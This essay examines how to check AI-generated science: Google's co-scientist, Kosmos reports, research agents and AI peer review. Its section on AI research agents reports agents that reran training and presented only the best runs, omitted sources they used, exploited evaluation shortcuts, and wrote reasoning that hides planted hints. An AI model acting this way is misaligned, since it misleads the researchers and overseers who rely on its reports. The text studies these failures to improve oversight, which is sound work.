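In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) present the match as a way to test the AI without waiting the decades it may take to test its hypotheses. Scientists can instead test it immediately on a question whose answer only they know. This resembles CASP's blind tests of protein structure prediction, but there was only one target, and the people who chose it also judged the answer and published the result jointly with Google.

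### Was the idea new?

Much of the answer was already in print. The 2019 paper mentions that phage-inducible islands move between bacteria of different genera, and *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome*, a 2022 review, notes that they use several phages as helpers. In 2023 Penadés's group published a paper about how cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. A commenter in the online discussion *Sparks of original thought* objected that the group had given the co-scientist its own related work, and the system had indeed received the 2023 paper. Penadés said that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and credited the system with putting the bits together.

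In 2023 the group thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside cells. The co-scientist may have reached the right answer because it overlooked the same-cell restriction, which the experts took seriously. Gottweis and Weng's team summarise its hypothesis as cf-PICIs interacting with diverse phage tails to widen their host range. Someone who had read the three earlier papers could reach that hypothesis in one step, but working out that cf-PICIs use free-floating tails would have been a larger step.

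A critic would need the complete prompt and every document attached to it to judge how large a step the system took. According to a 2025 feature in Nature, users can attach papers to a request and the agents search the internet, so the critic would also need a record of the pages the agents opened. The unpublished result could also have reached Gemini through its training data, for example in a thesis or a conference abstract, and only Google can search that data.

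Rerunning the system would probably provide the most informative evidence. A critic could remove the 2023 paper from both the prompt and the search results, use a version of Gemini trained before it appeared, and repeat the question many times. If the tail hypothesis usually stayed at the top, the system did not depend on the paper, but if it disappeared, the paper had supplied most of the idea. The critic would also want to know how many other unpublished findings scientists had tried on the system, because one match in two attempts is much more impressive than one in fifty.

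Penadés said that the system had offered four other hypotheses, that all of them made sense, and that his group was working on one the group had never considered. That hypothesis is a better test of the system's originality because the answer could not have leaked to it.

### Hypothesis or evidence

In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn discuss an imaginary system, AlphaPot, which has learned from a large collection of scanned pottery to reconstruct the missing parts of a broken pot. If its reconstruction is only a hypothesis, archaeologists have to look for evidence that the pot had that shape, but if it is evidence, they can use it straight away to argue about where the pot came from and who traded it.

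The two philosophers think such output can at least be higher-order evidence, Wendy Parker's term for evidence that other evidence exists. They argue more tentatively that a well-tested system might produce new evidence of its own, because it can find patterns that experts cannot extract from the same data. They make this argument only for archaeology and other historical sciences, though they suggest the question may extend to fields such as drug discovery.

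What critics can ask for depends on the label. If the tail explanation is a hypothesis, they can ask whether it is plausible, new and testable. How Gemini arrived at it belongs to the context of discovery, and the evidence for it comes from the experiments at Imperial. If it is higher-order evidence, critics can ask which publications it draws on and whether they support it. This label seems to fit the bacterial case best. A developer who wants the output to count as evidence in its own right has to provide much more, including the system's error rate on similar questions and enough information about its training data to rule out that the answer leaked into it.

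The error rate determines how far an answer should change anyone's mind. Suppose a biologist gives a mechanism a 10% chance of being right, and in blind tests the co-scientist ranks a mechanism first 60% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. If the co-scientist ranks this mechanism first, the biologist should raise the estimate to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. One successful match is far too little data to estimate those two rates.

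The experiments on the bacterial mechanism came before the co-scientist proposed it, but later accounts have obscured this order. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* presents the system as having proposed the mechanism before experiments validated it, and counts it among "experimentally verified discoveries". Even the *Nature* paper on the co-scientist has a caption saying that laboratory experiments "subsequently verified" all the hypotheses, although it also calls the bacterial finding "then unpublished". *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready for testing for a broader discovery.

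### New experiments on the co-scientist's suggestions

In two other projects, researchers tested the system's suggestions after it made them. Gottweis and colleagues report that several drugs and drug combinations it proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia killed cancer cells in the laboratory at doses realistic for patients. For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, it suggested targets among the proteins that control which genes are active. Experiments on organoids, small lumps of human liver tissue grown in a dish, showed less scarring and some regrowth of liver cells.

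In PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Gary Peltz of Stanford, who worked on the liver project, said his team used a single prompt and published it with the system's reply in a supplement. The prompt named the area of biology and the experimental method, so readers can see how far Peltz had narrowed the search before the system began.

Contamination matters less here, because an experiment can show whether a drug kills the cells even if the idea came from an old paper. But many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in patients. Peltz, Penadés and Costa also co-authored the *Nature* paper, so replication by an unconnected laboratory would add considerable evidence.

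### A Kosmos run

Kosmos goes further than the co-scientist because it analyses data and draws conclusions. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kosmos* that a scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and the system then works alone for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it launches up to ten tasks, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. It stores summaries of the results in a shared record, called a world model, and uses them to choose the next tasks. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports, and every statement in them cites a paper or a notebook containing the code and its output.

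In one run, Kosmos received data on gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months. Its objective was to explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which Alzheimer's disease affects early, are more vulnerable than similar neurons elsewhere. Kosmos found that a gene for a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane, became less active with age in the vulnerable neurons. It checked whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them declined too. It also found in the literature that one of these fats acts as an "eat-me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells, when it appears on the outside of a neuron. It then found that microglial genes for sensing and engulfing such cells had become more active. Kosmos concluded that ageing neurons lose their flippases, display the signal, and are engulfed by microglia.

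### What the experts judged

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Scientists tried to reproduce each data statement with their own analysis and to confirm each literature statement in published papers. They could not see Kosmos's code or citations for the statements, which made it harder for them to repeat its mistakes. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

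| Kind of statement | Judged accurate | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The abstract calls the judges independent but does not name them. According to the list of contributions, several co-authors "provided scientific evaluation of Kosmos output", so it is hard to tell how independent the judges were. If a judge was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again, which may have raised the score slightly.

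Two of the rejected statements show the difference between the categories. Both come from a run on brain chemistry in mice that researchers had cooled into a state resembling hibernation. In the first, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the mice kept warm for comparison. The judge found no significant correlation, and Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. In the second, Kosmos inferred that the brain was adapting to the cold because polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. The judge was not convinced that such a small difference mattered, especially since untreated mice were in between, at 30.6%. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

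The 58% accuracy rate for interpretations is uncertain because it is based on only 19 statements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The standard was also lenient. Judges were instructed to assume that the results behind each interpretation were correct and to decide only whether the inference was reasonable, so a reasonable inference from a wrong result still counted as accurate.

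### From single statements to a conclusion

The argument about flippases depends on at least five statements. Three come from data (the first flippase declines, the others decline too, and the microglial genes become more active), one comes from the literature, and the last is an interpretation that joins them. If each had the average accuracy for its kind, and the errors were independent, the chance that all five were correct would be 0.855³ × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 30%. Using the overall accuracy of 79.4% for every statement gives 0.794⁵, or about 32%. At that overall rate, about five of the roughly 25 claims in a typical Kosmos narrative would be wrong on average.

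The errors are probably not independent. If Kosmos mixes up the values for some mice, every later statement that uses those values may be wrong, while a report without that mistake may be almost entirely right. Such clustering raises the chance that all five statements are sound, though never above 58%, the chance for the weakest one. A conclusion may also be correct despite one bad statement if other evidence supports it. The 30% is therefore best read as a warning about unchecked reports with this structure, not as an estimate for the flippase finding, which Edison selected and then checked further.

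### How Edison and others checked the findings

Edison tested the flippase claim further by having its own data analysis agent check it in five separate attempts on each dataset. All five attempts supported the claim on the original data, as did all five on another group's mouse data and four of five on data from people with Alzheimer's disease. The new datasets make it less likely that the pattern was peculiar to the first mice. The repeated attempts add less evidence, since the same agent had helped to produce the claim and could make the same errors again. All these datasets measure gene activity and do not show neurons displaying the signal or microglia eating them, so the interpretation still needs an experiment.

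To check a Kosmos finding about scarring of the heart, researchers repeated the genetic analysis with their own code. Each analysis identified 32 proteins, 31 of them the same, and both ranked SOD2 first. This is good evidence that Kosmos carried out the analysis properly, but both analyses used the same data and much the same method. Laboratory experiments on SOD2 were under way when the paper appeared.

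Three of the seven findings that Edison highlights reproduce results that people had already obtained, which raises the same worry about contamination as the bacterial case. One of these results, about the wiring of neurons, had been online as a preprint for months, so the team reran Kosmos with models trained before the preprint appeared and got the main results again. Even so, the prompt asked Kosmos to examine how the measurements were distributed and related, which was the subject of the preprint's main results. A similar rerun with older models would help to settle what information the co-scientist already had.

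Melbourne Medical School has set up a pilot programme outside the developers' own collaborations. In it, three teams try AI co-scientists on their own research problems, in runs of up to twelve hours, according to the University of Melbourne's *When AI co-scientists accelerate the pace of science*. Trials like this can show how often the systems help scientists who had no part in building or promoting them.

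### What the links let critics see

A link to a notebook lets a critic object to a specific step in the analysis. Someone who doubts the correlation in the warm mice can open the code and look for the point where the values got mixed up. In 2023, a critic of the A-Lab had to trace published graphs to be this specific.

Readers can also use the links to find weak evidence that might not be apparent from the prose. In a run on type 2 diabetes, Kosmos considered 12 proteins that might regulate a group of five genes, searched several databases, and found one significant result, with a p-value of 0.042. If it tested all 12 and did not correct for the number of tests, the chance of at least one significant result by luck alone would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A reader can open the notebook to see whether Kosmos made the correction.

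Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis. At that rate, it would take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work, to reread the 1,500 papers and repeat the 166 analyses of an average Kosmos run. Critics will have to choose which links to follow, and the interpretations are a sensible place to start.

A link cannot lead readers to an analysis that Kosmos never ran or a run that nobody reported. Mitchener and colleagues mention that preliminary runs for three of the seven findings gave different results depending on how people had prepared the data, but they do not show those results. The prompt for a solar cell study includes a warning that Kosmos had "previously miscalculated" one quantity, so there had been at least one earlier attempt. In a run on Alzheimer's disease, the researchers compared reports from the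 8th and 35th cycles, preferred the earlier one, rewrote its titles and summaries, and had Kosmos produce a final report from their version. Readers know about these choices only because the paper or its supplement mentions them. To judge whether a striking result is luck, a critic needs a list of all the runs, including the abandoned ones, and some assurance that the prose describes the code faithfully.

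Sometimes the data lack a measurement that a conclusion depends on. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. The dataset recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the brains were producing it, so no analysis of it could rule out new production. Even if every link in that report were correct, a critic would need to know enough biochemistry to notice the missing measurement.

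## AI research agents: what the report says and what the agent did

Readers of a Kosmos report can trace a statement to its code, but they can't see unreported runs. In AI research, several groups have recently given agents a research task, recorded everything the agents did, and compared that record with what the agents wrote at the end. These comparisons help show when a critic can rely on the reasons an AI gives for its result.

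### A training method that hardly worked

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat.

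Neither came close to SDPO. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. The figure rises to 35% if we ignore that Sol's method made training much slower. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

When the models got stuck, they reran almost identical training and picked the better results. Suppose the existing method scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 from run to run, and a new method has no effect. One run of the new method is as likely to score below 60 as above it, but the best of ten runs will average about 61.5. If the agent reports only the best run, the method appears to work.

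| Model | What it presented in its write-up | What Epoch found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | A new technique that improved the score, with a passing mention of reruns for some measures | No improvement from the technique; the claimed gain was random variation between reruns |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A new method, with no mention of reruns | 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently from copying earlier methods |

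Both models had noted in their working transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Owen and Bye cannot tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. They say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", because the models mostly misled by leaving things out. Epoch's staff could find the omissions because they had run the test and had the transcripts. Someone with only the write-ups would have had to repeat the training to find them.

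Agents can also get a high score by exploiting a weakness in the test. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research tasks, each the best of three attempts by one model at one task. Only three contained a new idea and 16 exploited a shortcut in the evaluation, but the scores alone did not show which ones.

### Two papers that their judges rejected

Agents don't always hide their failures. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) persuaded the researchers who wrote two unpublished papers to give their research questions to an agent and judge its work. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data.

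The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, and access to the internet and to chips for experiments. It did all the engineering without help and ran hundreds of experiments. The judges scored its papers as if for a leading AI conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute helped review the paper on personas, which got a 2. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the other paper and gave it a 1.

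Africa found the experiments "bizarre" and wrote that "the results seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". The agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and one of its measures may have been circular. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

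The judges knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been stricter than ordinary referees. But their objections are specific enough for other experts to assess. In a second test on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

The agent's logs help explain why the papers were poor. For the personas question, the agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It got some encouraging results from the first method and stopped exploring after five hours, without trying the other two. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

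Kirgis and colleagues also read the raw model output and all the code, and found no experiments that the agent had hidden or misrepresented. When the agent tested its persona method against a rival method with the same training budget, the result overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent dropped it. So an agent can report its results honestly and still draw a bad conclusion from them.

It is unclear why these agents behaved better than Epoch's. Epoch asked for a higher score, which may lead a model to try variations until one scores well, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a publishable paper. The models were also different, and with so few runs the difference in behavior could be due to chance.

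The agent also supplied a script that reproduces every result in its paper. Such a script is useful, but it regenerates only the results that the agent kept. If Fable 5 had supplied a script that fixed the random numbers used in training, that script would have reproduced the lucky run exactly.

### Counting ignored evidence

In a much larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how agents treat evidence while they work. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as simulating how a material melts. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, it has to identify the metal ions in a limited sample of a solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids. In another, it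 has to work out a hidden network of resistors from measurements between pairs of points.

To study the reasoning, the team turned a sample of traces into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and drew arrows between steps that depended on each other. Suppose an agent guesses that a solution contains silver, adds chloride, and sees no solid form. Silver chloride is a white solid, so this result counts against silver. If the agent then drops the guess, an arrow connects the evidence to an update. If it reports silver anyway and never refers to the result, no arrow leads from the evidence, and the trace counts as having ignored evidence. If the agent had never tested for silver, the hypothesis would count as untested. The team also lists unresolved contradictions as a fault.

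| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent gathers evidence and ignores it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and does not test it | 53% |
| The agent changes a belief because evidence refutes it | 26% |
| The agent brings several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% counts every trace in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, so it doesn't show that agents ignored most of their evidence. If an agent overlooked one result in ten, at random, 69% of traces with eleven results would contain at least one lapse. Ignoring a result is also sometimes harmless. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a known procedure, where the agents did best. The figure for untested hypotheses is more worrying, because it rose to 63% in the tasks that depend on testing them.

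Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the three models under study, so it labelled some of its own work. On 25 traces that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with each other. This makes a serious bias unlikely, though 25 traces is a small sample.

The models are a bigger limitation. The other two were GPT-4o, from 2024, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress since then. The AI company Prime Intellect tested newer agents on speeding up the training of a small language model and found large differences in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. The rates for the best current models could therefore be quite different from the 2026 rates.

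Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that knowledge from such agents "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". This seems right for the agents they tested, whose chance of succeeding six times in a row on the tasks of identifying ions and molecules was below 5%. But a chemist who doubts that a solution contains silver can add chloride to a fresh sample, and the result will justify or refute the answer, however badly the agent reasoned.

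### Planted hints

The graphs are based on what the agents wrote, and a model may use information without writing that it did. To test for this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning.

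In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models' written reasoning mentioned what had influenced their answers. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The team also trained models on questions with hints pointing to wrong answers, and rewarded them for giving those answers. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of these tests their reasoning mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. Some models gave a made-up argument for the wrong answer instead.

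A model can take an answer from a simple hint without any visible work. Later in 2025, the testing organisation METR used hints that took several steps to decode and found that models almost always worked through them in writing. Long calculations may therefore be harder to leave out of a trace than simple clues. This is encouraging for research traces, where much of the work is long, but a decision to drop an inconvenient run can be very short and so may still be left out.

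The 2025 percentages describe models that are now old. Epoch's October 2026 test is newer, but it had no planted hint, and four models on one task are too few to give a rate. Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it did not mention SDPO or attribute its method to earlier work. Owen and Bye could tell that Astra knew of SDPO partly because it had searched the provided code for the word "SDPO".

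Sol and Fable 5, on the other hand, were fairly candid in their transcripts but left the awkward facts out of their write-ups. So besides the write-up, a critic should ask for the transcript, including both the reasoning and the record of commands and searches. An admission in the reasoning is useful evidence of a problem, but not finding one is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

Given the hint experiments, some of the evidence that agents appeared to ignore in the graphs may have influenced them without their mentioning it. The study measured how well the agents' written reasoning used evidence. That matters to a critic who has to rely on the reasoning, but it may not be a good measure of how the models reached their answers.

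### When an unfaithful account is good enough

A model can misdescribe how it reached an answer and still give a good argument for it. If it copies the answer to an algebra problem from a hint and then writes out a correct derivation, the derivation still proves the answer. Human scientists do something similar when they leave their dead ends out of their papers. Some philosophers think people give reasons mainly to justify themselves to others, not to report what went on in their heads.

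This defence works when readers can check the argument on its own. A Lean proof is the clearest case. Nguyen also did not need the agent's logs to see that a few failed signals cannot rule out all the others. When the models that Anthropic trained invented arguments for wrong answers, a competent reader could have found the mistakes in those arguments.

The defence fails when the argument depends on something the agent did but did not report. Fable 5 argued, in effect, that its technique was an improvement because it scored higher than the existing method. That inference is reasonable if the comparison is fair. But a reader who checked every step of the write-up and agreed with it would still be wrong, because the reruns had made the comparison unfair.

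A critic can sometimes make up for the missing information by producing new data. Anyone with Fable 5's code and enough chips could run its method ten times, average the scores, and see that the improvement had disappeared. This costs money, but it does not require trusting the agent or its developer. When the data are hard to collect again, such as records from one group of patients, the critic cannot do this and needs to know how many analyses the agent tried before it found the one it reported.

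To judge an agent's claim that nothing worked, a reader also has to know what it tried and how hard it tried. According to the logs of the personas run, the agent never tried two of the three planned methods.

### What a trace would have to record

A useful trace would start with the code, settings and result of every run, including the abandoned ones. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) comes close. Its agent raised a score on CIFAR-10, a standard image recognition test, by 27 percentage points, and the study counts both the ideas that worked and those that failed. Four of the first six ideas succeeded, with an average gain of 5.71 points. Five of the next seven succeeded, but gained only 0.32 points on average. After that, the agent tried many more ideas with almost no benefit. About four-fifths of the total gain came from the first success,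 so a paper that simply listed all the successful ideas as discoveries would have been misleading.

The trace should also show when the agent made its choices. If the agent chooses its measure of success before a run, it cannot switch afterwards to the one that makes its results look best. A dated plan would let readers see that an agent had allowed 42 hours for exploration and used five of them.

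Critics also need to see what the agent drew on, meaning the prompt, the files it opened and the searches it made, which is how Epoch caught Astra's use of SDPO. The trace cannot show everything a model remembers from training, so the developer would have to state what the training data covered and its cutoff date. The record should also include the scoring code and any attempt by the agent to read or change it. Otherwise critics could easily miss shortcuts like the 16 that *Beyond Final Scores* found.

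The report should also describe any human help. Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions. They fixed a software bug, gave the agents another 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. None of these supplied an idea, but readers can judge that only because Kirgis and colleagues disclosed them.

The agent should not be able to edit this record. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent in which a component that the agent cannot change holds the scoring programs, the private test data and the archive of past work. The designers did this because they consider their agents "strong enough to game any scorer they can read". They also had a separate verifier, not the agent's own, check every claim. This protects the record from the agent but not from the developer, who could still delete an embarrassing run or publish only the best project out of fifty. Similarly,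 Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only those that get in. To guard against this, someone other than the developer would have to keep a list of the projects from the time they began.

Complete traces are long, and some contain confidential material. Kirgis and colleagues held back the detailed logs for one of their two questions because the human authors' paper was not yet public. But a table of runs and results can be short enough to publish with the paper, and could have shown readers how often Fable 5 and Sol repeated their training.

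## AI referees: the Agents4Science conference and errors that models share

Experts found the weaknesses in the agents' papers by reading them closely, and often by reading the logs. Journals were already short of referees before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, so some researchers propose that AI systems referee papers. The Agents4Science conference tried this in October 2025, and larger trials followed. AI referees find real mistakes quickly and cheaply, but it is harder to know what to conclude when several of them find nothing wrong.

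### How Agents4Science chose its papers

Researchers at Stanford and the company Together AI organised Agents4Science for papers whose main author was an AI system. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the conference received 315 submissions. The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who could not see the AI reviews. The organisers then considered both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

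GPT-5 gave the lowest scores, averaging 2.30, compared with 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. A paper could therefore reach a human expert with a 3 from both GPT-5 and Claude if Gemini gave it a 6. On the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini's review of one paper included the phrases "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper reported only the good results.

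The models also caught real errors. One review pointed out that a paper named two different genes as its best predictor of how a disease would develop, and another that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. A separate program searched the web for every reference and, in 56% of the papers, flagged at least one as possibly invented. Finding mistakes like these takes patience but not much expertise.

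The experts did not read the 174 papers that scored below 4, so nobody knows how many good papers the models rejected. Even a small random sample of the rejected papers would have given an estimate. Outsiders can still take such a sample, because Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page makes all the submissions, reviews and scores public. One person's analysis of these data, *can ai replace human paper reviewers*, found that all 751 AI reviews were marked with total confidence, even when two of them reached opposite conclusions about the same paper. An editor could not have used the stated confidence to choose between them.

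### Speed, coverage and mistakes that people missed

AAAI, a major AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which examined each paper in five stages, could run code to test the mathematics, searched for earlier work and then criticised its own draft review. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper, using computing donated by OpenAI.

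In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap in finding technical errors. They also thought that the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more errors of their own. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught.

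King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, make the strongest claim for AI review. They collected 134 reviews that well-paid experts had written of 124 unpublished papers, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it could also see the paper. The AI reviews had about a third the rate of incorrect claims. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company to avoid bias towards a related model, but models from different companies may still share preferences. Three former journal editors, judging blind, also mostly preferred the AI reviews. Their judgements are better evidence, although they covered only ten pairs.

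Scientists have also judged AI criticisms one at a time. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, a reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

The mathematician Tim Gehrunger and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol look for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 recent papers. It reported major errors in 39 of them, about 6%, according to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Counterexamples are probably the most useful kind of AI criticism, because the theorem's author can check them directly.

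Human referees often miss errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had planted. AI referees miss planted flaws too. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) put one flaw into each of 200 articles from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and four current models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the unaltered articles and another for all of them, so the outcome of a review would have depended heavily on the choice of model.

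AAAI's system did slightly better on a different test, finding 64% of 783 planted errors. A language model planted those errors, and another checked whether each review mentioned them. The test may therefore leave out kinds of error that language models tend not to generate.

### When two referees miss the same flaw

Errors that AI referees share matter more when two of them approve a paper than when one objects to it. People can check an objection, but after two approvals an editor wants to know how likely it is that both referees missed a flaw.

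Suppose each referee misses a given flaw with probability 0.2. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂:

chance that both err = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two referees' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the referees always err together. When both rates are 0.2, the square root is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both referees miss a flaw is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times the 4% chance if their errors were unrelated.

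The value of a third referee depends on how often it catches flaws that the other two missed. If it comes from the same developer as one of them, it might plausibly miss nine in ten of those flaws.

| Referees | Chance that all of them miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| One model | 20% |
| Two models with unrelated errors | 4% |
| Two models with a correlation of 0.5 | 12% |
| The same two, plus a related model that misses nine in ten of the flaws they both missed | 10.8% |
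| The same two, plus an unrelated referee who misses 20% of flaws | 2.4% |
| The same two, plus an unrelated referee who misses 50% of flaws | 6% |

The related model adds very little. Even a referee who misses half of all flaws is more useful, provided that those misses are independent of the models' misses.

### How similar the errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. A second set of 349 models showed the same pattern. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of the agreement may come from tempting wrong options,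 or from questions whose official answer is itself wrong.

The 60% measures how often wrong answers match, so it cannot be used as ρ in the formula. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which a standard formula converts into 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. A tenth model of the same kind would add only about 0.03 of a vote. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

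Choosing models from different families seems to do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested 15 open models on true and false statements, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, the share rose slightly. The models' individual accuracy mattered more. The test used short statements, and errors in refereeing whole papers could be more or less correlated.

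The same team found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a statement and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. An editor could try this by asking AI referees, in separate requests, whether a sample is large enough and whether it is too small. The method cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

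Checking the same paper twice with the same model has a similar weakness. When Gehrunger's team looked at 137 mathematics papers from August and September 2026, the rate of major errors had dropped from 6% to 1.5%. He thinks some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. If so, the errors left in those papers are mostly ones the model misses, and a referee who runs it again will learn little. He also suggests that a model may be worse at spotting errors in an argument that AI wrote.

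Human referees add less independence when they consult the same models, because an editor who receives one human review and one AI review may then have two opinions from the same model. ICML, another large AI conference, banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models, but 22.5% of those reviewers admitted in a later survey to using one anyway. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had broken rules they had agreed to.

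### Using a tool for a purpose nobody has tested

A tool can work as its designers intended and still mislead people who use it for something else. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, the philosopher Carole Lee (2026) warns about "inference by false ascent", in which people describe a measure in more general terms than its original purpose justifies, and then use it for anything those terms cover. The journal impact factor began as a way for librarians to decide which journals to buy. People came to treat it as a measure of "scientific impact" in general, and then used it to judge individual papers and scientists.

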